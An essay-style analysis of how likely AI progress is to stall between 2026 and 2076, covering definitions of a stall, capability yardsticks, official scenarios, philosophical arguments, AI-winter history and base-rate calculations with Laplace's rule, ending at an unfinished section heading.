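# The probability that AI progress stalls over the next fifty years

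## What would count as a fifty-year stall

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or reading an X-ray. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, with more success in some decades than in others. Progress has been fast since about 2012, mainly because of deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a person. A fifty-year stall would mean that AI makes no significant progress between the end of 2026 and the end of 2076. Many people who follow the field think this is almost impossible, but whether they are right depends first on what counts as significant progress.

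Taken literally, a fifty-year stall is an extreme event, because a single real improvement in any of the fifty years would rule it out. People who say they expect AI to stall usually mean something milder, such as a few disappointing years, a crash in funding, or a long plateau that begins after several more advances. Any of those could be fairly likely while a literal fifty-year stall remains very unlikely.

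*What will be the value of the herein described AI winter index* (Anthony, 2018), a question on the prediction site Metaculus, asked forecasters to predict the value at the end of 2021 of an index created for the question. An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced funding and interest. The community's estimate was −0.632, and the actual value was −0.5. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the formula for the index, and a different formula could have given a different result.

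### Three kinds of stall, and a slowdown

Progress is significant if a stated measure shows that AI systems can do more, or can do the same things at a much lower cost. Four events need separate names.

| Event | Definition | A history that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-period stall | No significant progress at any time from the end of 2026 to the end of 2076 | The best system of 2076 is no better than the best of December 2026, and not much cheaper |
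| Lasting halt | Progress stops at some date at least ten years before the end of 2076 and has not resumed by then | Steady gains until 2045, then nothing |
| Temporary stall | Ten years or more without significant progress, then a recovery within the period | Nothing from 2031 to 2043, then a new method restarts the gains |
| Slowdown | Progress continues at a lower rate than in recent years | Gains that used to take one year take five |

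A whole-period stall is a lasting halt that begins on the first day. A lasting halt can also begin on any later date up to the end of 2066, so a whole-period stall cannot be more likely than a lasting halt.

Comparing the probabilities of a whole-period stall and a temporary one is harder, because no history can be both. Both can start with ten empty years from 2027 to 2036, but a whole-period stall needs forty more, and any recovery during that time makes the stall temporary. Suppose, for illustration, that an empty first decade has a 5% chance and that each empty decade has an even chance of leading to another. The whole-period stall then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.3%. A temporary stall beginning in 2027 has the remaining 4.7%, fifteen times as much, and temporary stalls that begin later would add to that. A whole-period stall could be more likely than a temporary one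 only if AI had less than an even chance of recovering in the forty years after an empty first decade.

A slowdown is not a stall at all, and it can last for the whole fifty years.

### Yardsticks

The most familiar measure of AI progress is the benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Over long periods, models run out of points to gain. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad exam on which top scores have levelled off near the maximum. Its harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, appeared in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%; Google's Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%. There is no obvious way to convert a score on one exam into a score on the other. Anyone using MMLU to measure the next fifty years of progress would already see a flat line, because scores are close to the exam's limit.

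Combined indices partly avoid this problem. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead on that index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Whether the release counts as an advance therefore depends on which benchmarks are used.

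A second yardstick is the length of task that a model can finish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed this measure and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do each task and times them. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve that gives a model's chance of success for each length of human working time. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a twelve-hour horizon has a roughly even chance of success at a task that would take a skilled person twelve hours, though models usually finish much sooner than people do. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success.

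The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts the horizon at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. Progress could slow sharply from that pace without stalling. If each further doubling took five years instead of months, the horizon would still double ten times in fifty years. That is a thousandfold increase, from 12 hours to about six years of full-time human work.

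The measure is rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that twelve-hour figure, because few of the tasks were still hard enough to test the models. METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that changing the assumptions about human working times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but moved the doubling time by less than 10%. This suggests that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves, which is fairly good news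 for a fifty-year question that depends on whether the horizons grow at all.

These task lengths may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the popular extrapolations predict. These findings are evidence that horizons are shorter and grow more slowly, but not that progress has stalled, because OpenAI's internal horizon still grew.

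The third yardstick is how the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance changes from year to year. That cost depends heavily on two quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which probably now exceeds 10²⁶ for the largest models. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute developers need to reach a given level of performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two OpenAI models: GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of tests. Both quantities have grown several-fold a year, but they are means to progress, not progress itself. AI would not have progressed if a training run ten times larger produced a model no better than the last.

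Economic effect is the measure most people care about, but it is the worst one for detecting a stall because it lags behind capability. Bengio and colleagues note that medical systems that match doctors' accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. Use of AI could therefore keep spreading, and output keep rising, for many years after the systems had stopped improving. Models could also improve with little economic effect. The whole-period stall is therefore defined by capability and cost, both of which have to stay flat.

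### Where AI stands in December 2026

The best systems are strong at tasks whose answers a computer can check, especially coding and mathematics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are still improving quickly at these tasks. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on them. Models do less well at work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful, though METR rates some newer models as borderline at this, whereas a year ago models were clearly below the bar. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,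 Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

A whole-period stall would leave AI's current strengths and weaknesses unchanged for fifty years. The best system available in 2076 would get the same scores on the tasks of 2026 as the best system of 2026, and using it would not cost much less.

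The fair baseline for a stall is the best system in existence at the end of 2026, released or not. METR formed its view of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published it on 9 November, so a company can have a better model for weeks before the public sees a result. Published scores might therefore have risen in early 2027 even if all research had ended on the last day of 2026.

### Hard cases

If capability freezes at its December 2026 level but prices keep falling, a large enough total fall means there is no whole-period stall. Small annual falls compound, so a price that drops by 5% a year ends the fifty years at a thirteenth of its starting level. The freeze would also be hard to maintain, because current models give better answers when they use more computing power on a question, and a fixed budget buys more computing power as the price drops. Better tools around an unchanged model could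 also raise capability. The Government Office for Science expects that even if progress slowed significantly, new ways of building AI into products could still bring gains.

If AI made a large leap in 2030 and then stayed flat for 46 years, nearly everyone alive in 2070 would correctly say that it had been stuck for decades. This would be a lasting halt, and about as long as one can be, but the leap in 2030 means it would not be a whole-period stall. Someone can therefore consistently give a 1% probability to a whole-period stall and 15% to a lasting halt.

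Progress might also end in success, with systems that do everything as well as it can be done. That would be a lasting halt, but it cannot explain a whole-period stall, because people still outperform the systems of December 2026 at some kinds of work, which shows that better performance is possible. Present methods could have a ceiling much lower than the limit of what is possible.

The most awkward case is a public ban under which someone secretly continues development. If the secret systems improve, AI has progressed and there is no stall, even if every public measure is flat and a betting market would pay out on a stall. Outsiders already see only part of what developers do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, on the ground that it could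 speed up other developers. Anthropic was cooperating with that assessment, and outsiders would see much less under a ban, when everyone involved would want to hide the work.

### The official stall scenarios for 2030

Two publications of February 2026 contain a scenario in which progress stalls. The fuller version is in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It describes a plateau that begins soon after 2025 and leaves the best systems of mid-2030 much like those of 2025, although companies keep refining them and their use keeps spreading. The change is about zero on all nine of the OECD's capability scales, which run from 1 to 5, with 5 as human level. The paper compares this plateau to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose steeply from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled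 off at around 500 knots. Bengio and colleagues developed the other version with the OECD, so the two are not independent. Their version uses the same comparison and gives similar causes for a stall: diminishing returns from larger training runs, shortages of computing resources or other inputs, a large drop in investment, or a lack of major new ideas.

Hobbs and colleagues call the scenario plausible but give it no probability. They cite signs that larger models have improved less than developers expected, and the risk that training in step-by-step reasoning helps little outside mathematics and code. But they also say that some useful new algorithms are likely between 2025 and 2030, and that even disappointing returns would probably bring small improvements. Both counter-arguments get stronger over longer periods. If a useful new idea is likely within five years, fifty years offer ten such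 chances.

The OECD's plateau is also looser than a whole-period stall. Using evidence up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues took the length of software task that models could finish half the time and had it double once before levelling off at 4 hours. By METR's measure, a doubling could well count as progress. Models had passed that ceiling by the month of publication. The February 2026 estimate was 12 hours, and the lower end of Cotra's interval was 5.3 hours. In the Government Office for Science's June 2026 set, progress slows on the lowest of the three paths, but none of the five scenarios is a stall.

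A plateau could still begin at the end of 2026 and last until the end of 2030, but it would have to last another 46 years to become a whole-period stall. If progress, once stopped, has a fixed 10% chance of restarting each year, a four-year plateau has a 0.8% chance of lasting the remaining 46 years. At 5% a year the chance is 9%, and at 2% it is 39%. Whether a plateau becomes a whole-period stall therefore depends mostly on how readily a stalled technology recovers. The 2030 scenarios don't estimate this or extend past that year, and the causes they list could last three years or thirty.

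## The argument that progress will continue

Someone can be confident that AI will improve over the next fifty years without trusting any trend line. The usual grounds are a short argument about what is possible and what people want. Fitted to the question of a stall, it has four premises:

1. Systems better than the best of December 2026, or equally good and much cheaper, are physically possible.
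2. People can work out how to build some of them within fifty years.
3. Such systems are valuable enough that someone will keep trying.
4. Nothing short of the destruction of civilisation would stop everyone for good.

If all four hold and civilisation survives, a stall lasting the whole fifty years seems very unlikely. The people who made the argument famous meant it to prove a much stronger claim, that machines will one day outthink humans. Most of their critics attack that claim, and only some of the objections also apply to the weaker claim about a stall.

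### Harris's two doors

The best-known version of this argument comes from the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris. In *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us*, the edited text of a TED talk, Harris (2016) describes two possible futures. In one, people stop making progress in building intelligent machines. In the other, they keep improving the machines until the machines are smarter than they are. Harris suggests that a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact could stop progress. He argues that intelligence is so valuable that people will keep improving their technology "if we are at all able to", so only the ruin of civilisation could stop them.

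Harris's talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* makes three assumptions: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. Harris adds that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress eventually leads to superintelligence. Ignoring the rate is a weakness if the question is when superintelligence will arrive. It is much less of a problem when asking whether progress will stall, because the rate then matters only if it is so low that fifty years pass without one significant gain.

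But Harris's two doors leave out many possibilities. The first door is a permanent stop, lasting "generation after generation", whereas a whole-period stall could end in 2077, so a smaller disaster might be enough to cause it. Progress could also continue for twenty years and then stop, which fits neither door. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) sorts long-run futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. People survive without steady technological advance in two of these categories.

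### The AI Impacts version

*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), from AI Impacts, the research group associated with Katja Grace, defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and substantially beat them at some. Seven of the ten steps in its argument concern whether people could build such AI. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible. There is no known reason to think brains are near the limit, and machines have some built-in advantages, so superhuman AI is very likely possible too. That possibility strongly suggests that people could create it. Existing AI already does many human-like things at some level, which suggests that modified versions of its methods could match people.

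The last three steps of the argument are that superhuman AI would be very valuable, that its value would create large incentives to build it, and that someone will therefore probably do so. AI Impacts calls the step about incentives "relatively uncertain". It concludes only that superhuman AI will probably arrive at some point, and gives no date.

### Whether better systems are possible

The brain is the main evidence for the first premise. Harris (2015), in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, describes it as 1,200 cc of "salty porridge" that has somehow acquired general intelligence, and sees no reason why an advanced enough computer couldn't do the same. AI Impacts points out that no single brain can do every job as well as the best person at that job, so one brain doesn't prove that a machine could. But all human brains taken together do perform at that level, and using one of them for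 a task takes only one person's labour.

AI could still advance even if intelligence does not extend far above the human level. People do some kinds of work better than the best systems of December 2026, so a system that kept all the strengths of those systems and matched a competent person at one more kind of work would be an advance.

Ability can probably extend above the human level, at least for many tasks. AI Impacts grants that people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly and would gain little from choosing lunch off a menu more cleverly. But a machine could still do such things faster or more cheaply. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer's clock ticks about two billion times. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that people can handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems because their time, memory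 and attention are limited. It disagrees with Elon Musk and with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who regard the brain as extremely general.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept that the brain is entirely physical but reject the inference from brains to machines. They object that computers run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of something as complex as a person in a changing environment. A system that learns from data is reliable only if later situations resemble those it learned from. They argue that human life is non-ergodic, which roughly means that an average over many cases can be a bad guide to any one history.

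Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble to illustrate how average wealth can rise while nearly every player's wealth drifts towards zero. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, because the mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a typical player who keeps going has about as many losses as wins, and one of each multiplies wealth by 0.9, a fall of about 5% a round. Landgrebe and Smith think real life is much less regular than this gamble, and conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence.

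In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives two arguments that progress will continue. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to approximate its patterns of behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. That seems to be more than Chalmers's argument requires, since approximating the brain's behaviour may not require every particle. His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or a mathematical model of the mind, so people, who can plan, should manage it faster. Chalmers concedes that evolution may have needed a great deal of luck, or a history too long and complicated to repeat.

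This dispute need not be settled here, because Landgrebe and Smith deny only that AI can reach general intelligence. They accept that language models are very effective in software work when people review the output carefully. If AI has a limit below general human ability, it can still improve towards that limit and get cheaper as it does. Progress would stall for the whole period only if the limit were almost exactly AI's level in December 2026 and prices also stopped falling much. Chalmers considers a similar coincidence, in which humans can create intelligence up to the human level but no further, and finds it not very plausible.

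### Whether people can find them

Something can be physically possible without anyone being able to make it. AI Impacts gives the example of the exact arrangement of water going over Niagara Falls during the last ten minutes. That arrangement is physically possible, since it just occurred, but engineers may never be able to reproduce it. Another example is the hash function, which scrambles any input into a short code. Computing the code is easy, but finding an input that gives a chosen code can be hopeless.

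AI Impacts gives two natural reasons why people might be unable to build an object that could exist. It may be too hard to turn a description of the object into instructions for building it, or the instructions may demand impossible precision. AI Impacts says that neither seems to apply to intelligence, but doesn't argue the point at length. The best support for it is probably that a developer doesn't have to reproduce any particular brain. Recreating the last ten minutes at Niagara would require one exact arrangement of water, whereas a huge number of designs may count as a better AI system.

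Even so, a method can produce an intelligent system without leading to better ones. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that getting better at it doesn't produce smarter children, so it isn't extendible. Copying a brain more accurately doesn't produce a better brain either. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, and so far it has been. Within a few years, the software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate have grown from minutes to hours in length.

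Landgrebe and Smith distrust evidence of this kind, though they criticize exam-style benchmarks rather than measures of task length. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a popular coding benchmark that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems, and found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. On a harder benchmark built to limit such leaks, leading models scored about 23% at its release, against more than 70% for comparable models on the old one. But Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the gap comes from the harder tasks. Some of the flawed tests also rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are, and models still show measurable, if more modest, performance on tests that resist leaks. These problems are a good reason to doubt particular scores,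 but they do little to show that AI hasn't been improving.

Past improvement doesn't guarantee further progress, and Chalmers warned that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and that disappointment had followed optimistic predictions. The boldest claim that progress will continue anyway is Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if research does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour the sand determines where piles form first, but enough sand will fill the whole box.

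Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed. Either would be an exception for a particular capability. AI progress would stall for the whole fifty years only if every available improvement were an exception throughout that time. But because the conjecture is only about what happens "eventually", it could be true even if the possible technologies took a thousand years to develop, with long gaps between some advances.

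### Whether someone will keep trying

AI Impacts estimates that superhuman AI would be worth at least as much as the whole global labour market. That value gives developers a financial reason to build it only if they keep some of it. AI Impacts thinks they probably would keep a substantial part, as makers of commercial software do. It marks this step as uncertain because social or legal consequences could cancel the reward.

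Continued progress depends on the incentive to make the next improvement, which can be weak even if the eventual technology would be very valuable. Suppose the next model costs ten times as much to train as the last and competitors can match it within months. Its developer might reasonably decide not to build it, even if the world would gain far more than the training cost. Some valuable technologies have gone decades without getting much better, so a technology's value doesn't guarantee that it will keep improving.

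Still, this premise requires only that someone keep improving AI. A company that gave up on larger models would still save money by making its existing ones cheaper to run, and a large enough saving counts as progress. Universities and governments have reasons to continue that don't depend on sales. The premise would be false only if companies, universities and governments all gave up or failed for fifty years.

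Having many research groups lowers the chance of a stall only to the extent that they would fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that one group has a 2% chance each year of making a measurable gain. The chance that it finds nothing in fifty years is 36% (0.98⁵⁰). If ten such groups had independent luck, the chance that all of them would find nothing is about 0.004% (0.98⁵⁰⁰). But real groups read the same papers, use similar methods and buy chips from the same few suppliers, so an obstacle that stops one may well stop the others. In the worst case, all ten succeed or fail together, and the chance is 36% again. "Someone will keep trying" is therefore compatible with a wide range of probabilities of a stall, because it leaves open how fast anyone succeeds.

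### Whether only a catastrophe could stop everyone

The serious items on Harris's list of things that could stop progress are all disasters. Chalmers's list is wider, because he uses "defeater" for anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A civilisation in good order might decide that smarter machines are a bad idea and forbid the research. Harris says there is "no brake to pull", but that is a judgement about politics, and the value of intelligence doesn't prove it.

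The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. A more defensible version is that stopping everyone for fifty years would take either an enormous disaster or an unusually durable and widespread decision to stop. Chalmers says explicitly that the conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". Defeaters such as war, collapse and bans each need their own estimate, because facts about AI alone cannot show how likely they are. Chalmers also allows centuries for the first human-level AI to appear, so a fifty-year stall would not contradict the conclusion.

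### A critique from history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that such confidence depends more on beliefs about history than on technical facts. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't, and distinguish a strong and a weak form of each position.

| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
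| Transformationalists | Radical change is inevitable (Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil) | Radical change is likely if trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead (Margaret Boden) | Long-range forecasts are worth making, but the transformationalists use the wrong models (Theodore Modis) |

Kurzweil and Modis both fit curves to centuries of change but disagree about when the curves flatten. Fisher and Severini place the economist Daron Acemoglu close to the strong skeptics. Acemoglu limited an analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years and was skeptical of longer-term forecasts of AI's effect on research productivity.

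They argue that three questions divide the camps: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether people would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether technological growth will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. They say that science can't settle any of these and that a transformationalist needs a favourable answer to all three. They can point to an awkward precedent in the historian Henry Adams, who in the early 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

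This is a serious problem for anyone who is certain that AI will transform society, but a much smaller one for the claim that AI will make some significant progress by 2076. That claim doesn't depend on whether machines can be truly intelligent, because test scores and prices can improve either way. It also doesn't require a fifty-year forecast. AI can stall for the whole period only if it makes no significant progress in the first decade, and even someone who, like Acemoglu, won't forecast beyond ten years can judge how likely that is.

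Fisher and Severini's third question also matters less than it appears to. They describe technological growth as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks. In their stagnation world, bottlenecks dominate and each innovation takes more time and effort than the one before, but they still expect some innovations, though few. They also report Acemoglu's argument that a model trained on how people act will not do better than people. If that is right, AI may level off near human performance, but current systems can still improve at work where people outperform them.

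The critique does apply to the third and fourth premises, because the expectation that companies and governments will keep funding and permitting AI research for decades is a belief about history. Fisher and Severini add that the belief itself creates part of the incentive. Companies and states that think general intelligence is inevitable race to get it first, and the race makes it more likely. The reverse could also happen, with developers under less pressure to continue if investors lose faith. The critique also applies in full to a lasting halt, since a ten-year forecast made today doesn't cover 2050.

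### How far the argument reaches

If the argument is sound, AI progress is unlikely to stall for the whole fifty years. That would require a limit on AI capabilities near today's level, a failure shared by nearly everyone trying to advance AI, or something that stops them all from the start and for the full period.

The argument doesn't establish how unlikely a stall is, because AI Impacts uses phrases such as "very likely", which can't be multiplied into a percentage. For four premises to give 99% confidence in their conclusion, a person would need to be about 99.75% sure of each one, assuming the earlier ones are true. It is hard to be that sure about what investors and governments will do in the 2060s. But a false premise would not always mean a stall. For example, a worldwide ban might be possible and still never happen. The remaining 1% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a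 stall.

The conclusion also leaves room for a slowdown that lasts until 2076, and for a lasting halt that begins after a single advance.

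## How often AI and other technologies have stalled

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. It can give a percentage for the chance that AI stalls, which the argument from possibility and incentives does not. The closest cases for AI are its own earlier decades. Researchers usually date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The seven decades since then include two AI winters, usually dated to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993.

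### The two winters

The usual account of the 1970s begins with a very pessimistic survey of AI that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. The British government then ended its support for AI research at most universities. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, had given a few laboratories large sums with few conditions. Congress barred the agency from funding work without a direct military purpose, and by 1974 AI projects were struggling to find money.

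The historian Thomas Haigh rejects much of this story in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. He found that the field grew instead of shrinking. SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out and 3,500 by mid-1978. Haigh suspects that the cuts mainly hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches.

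Some systems did get better, though membership figures can't show this because they measure interest. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and then Emycin, which let people use the same reasoning program with rules about other subjects. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group began to use statistics learned from large amounts of text, instead of hand-written grammar, to recognise speech.

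The second winter is much harder to dispute. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers have written after interviewing specialists. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. The computer maker DEC claimed that two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. But Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its rules and their supporting infrastructure. Few companies could afford that. DARPA gave up on its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for expert-system software collapsed.

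Haigh thinks this slump lasted two decades, far longer than the usual dates for it. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. But most of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily during the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The technology kept improving anyway. In 1984 an IBM system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s people could buy software that gave usable transcriptions of continuous speech on a home computer. *Between the Booms*, Haigh's history of these years in *Communications of the ACM*, gives several other examples. Judea Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks gave programs a principled way to reason from uncertain evidence. Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten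 digits, and in 1996 NCR put them into its cheque-reading machines.

Much of this work was done under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, partly because mainstream AI had excluded neural networks. A count of grants for "artificial intelligence" would therefore have missed some of the research that later mattered most. Funding can collapse without progress stalling, at least if researchers have other ways to continue their work.

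### Chess ratings and solver speeds

Few measures of AI progress cover both AI winters, and the best of them is the strength of chess programs. Chess programs have Elo ratings, as human players do, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the best programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades, fairly smoothly from the 1960s until about 2008. At that rate, the best program at the end of either winter would have scored around 85% against the best program at its start.

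AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports similarly regular progress on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of ordinary gains. In Grace's data, ratings rose almost no further in the five years after that jump. Someone in 2013 could have made a decent case that computer chess had stalled, but later programs gained hundreds more points.

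Progress in solver speed has been more mixed. A satisfiability solver looks for a combination of true and false values that meets a list of logical conditions. In records that Grace took from the researcher João Marques-Silva, one test problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. But Marques-Silva had picked the problems to illustrate fast progress. In solver competitions between 2007 and 2011, typical gains were only 5–15% a year. No solver on Marques-Silva's list from 1994 to 2008 could solve another of his problems, c6288, so a measure based on that problem alone would have shown no progress for fourteen years.

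Better hardware accounts for much of these gains. Grace attributes very roughly half of the progress in chess to it. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) covers chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and finds that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement. It also finds that steady gains needed exponentially more computing power. In both AI winters, the chip industry helped sustain progress by making computers cheaper without relying on AI budgets. A future winter might lack that support if the money for better chips came largely from AI.

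Chess is also a narrow game, and Grace warns that easily measured abilities may improve faster than vaguer ones that matter more. In 1971 Terry Winograd finished SHRDLU, a program that discussed a table of toy blocks in English. Researchers hoped its methods would lead to general language understanding, but that didn't happen. Judged by open-ended conversation, AI may have made no progress for much of the next twenty years. Chess ratings rose throughout, so the winters weren't stalls in the sense used here, but a pessimist could reasonably count two stalled decades.

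### Laplace's rule, decade by decade

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns a short record like this into a probability. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). In Laplace's own example, someone who has seen the sun rise on N days out of N, and knows nothing else, should give tomorrow's sunrise a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2). The formula follows from assuming that the event has the same unknown chance in every trial, and that all values of that chance from 0 to 1 were equally likely before the first trial.

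Now let each decade since 1956 be a trial, and let the event be a stall. If none of the seven decades stalled, the next one has a 1/9 chance of stalling. If it does stall, the record becomes one in eight, and the chance for the decade after that rises to 2/10. Five stalled decades in a row have a probability of

1/9 × 2/10 × 3/11 × 4/12 × 5/13 = 1/1287, or about 0.08%.

If the winters count as two stalled decades out of seven, the result is

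3/9 × 4/10 × 5/11 × 6/12 × 7/13 = 7/429, or about 1.6%.

How one classifies the two AI winters therefore changes the answer by a factor of 21. The higher figure errs toward predicting a stall, because neither winter lasted ten years by the usual dates.

The fractions rise along each line because every stalled decade is evidence that stalls are more common than the earlier record suggested. Keeping the chance fixed at 1/9 would give about 1 in 59,000 for the five decades.

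The rule allows no other connection between decades. Once the underlying rate is known, a stall from 2027 to 2036 doesn't change the probability of a stall from 2037 to 2046. But whatever stopped AI for ten years, such as a ban or an exhausted method, might well still be there in the eleventh. Suppose the first decade keeps its 1/9 chance of a stall, but a stall then has an 80% chance of lasting through each further decade. The probability of a stall lasting all fifty years is then 4.6%, almost sixty times the original figure. If the chance of lasting through each further decade is 50%, it is 0.7%.

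However, 1/9 is probably too high. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* points out that the rule gives any event a 50% chance in its first trial, so it typically overestimates the probability of things that have never happened. In 1956, it would have given a 50% chance that AI would make no significant progress by 1966. The decades also aren't alike, because a few dozen people in a handful of laboratories did most of the early work and the field is now enormous.

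The choice of a decade as the trial matters more than any of this.

| Length of one trial | Past trials, with no stall | Stalled trials needed | Probability of a fifty-year stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1 | 1 | 1 in 3 |
| 25 years | 2 | 2 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 years | 7 | 5 | 1 in 1,287 |
| 5 years | 14 | 10 | about 1 in 3.3 million |
| 1 year | 70 | 50 | about 1 in 3 × 10³⁴ |

The last row also depends on every year since 1956 having brought significant progress, which is doubtful. But the main problem is that shorter trials create more supposedly independent chances for progress to resume. A trial should last about as long as the causes of stalls usually do, but AI has had too few stalls to estimate that length.

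*A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction to the naive use of the rule over time. Another option is to count advances, which avoids dividing time into intervals. If n significant advances arrived at random over 70 years, at a constant but unknown rate, a common choice of starting beliefs gives a probability of (70/120)ⁿ that none arrives in the next 50. Ten advances give 0.5% and twenty give 0.002%. The result depends on an arbitrary choice of how many advances to count, and the assumption of a constant rate is no more realistic than before.

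Laplace's rule also gives zero probability to any law without exceptions, no matter how many cases have fit it. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative that gives such laws some probability. Suppose someone starts with even odds between "no decade ever stalls" and Laplace's assumptions. After seven decades without a stall, the chance that the next five all stall falls to about 0.009%. The same method can also raise that chance by reserving some probability for a permanent change that starts now.

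### Davidson's semi-informative priors

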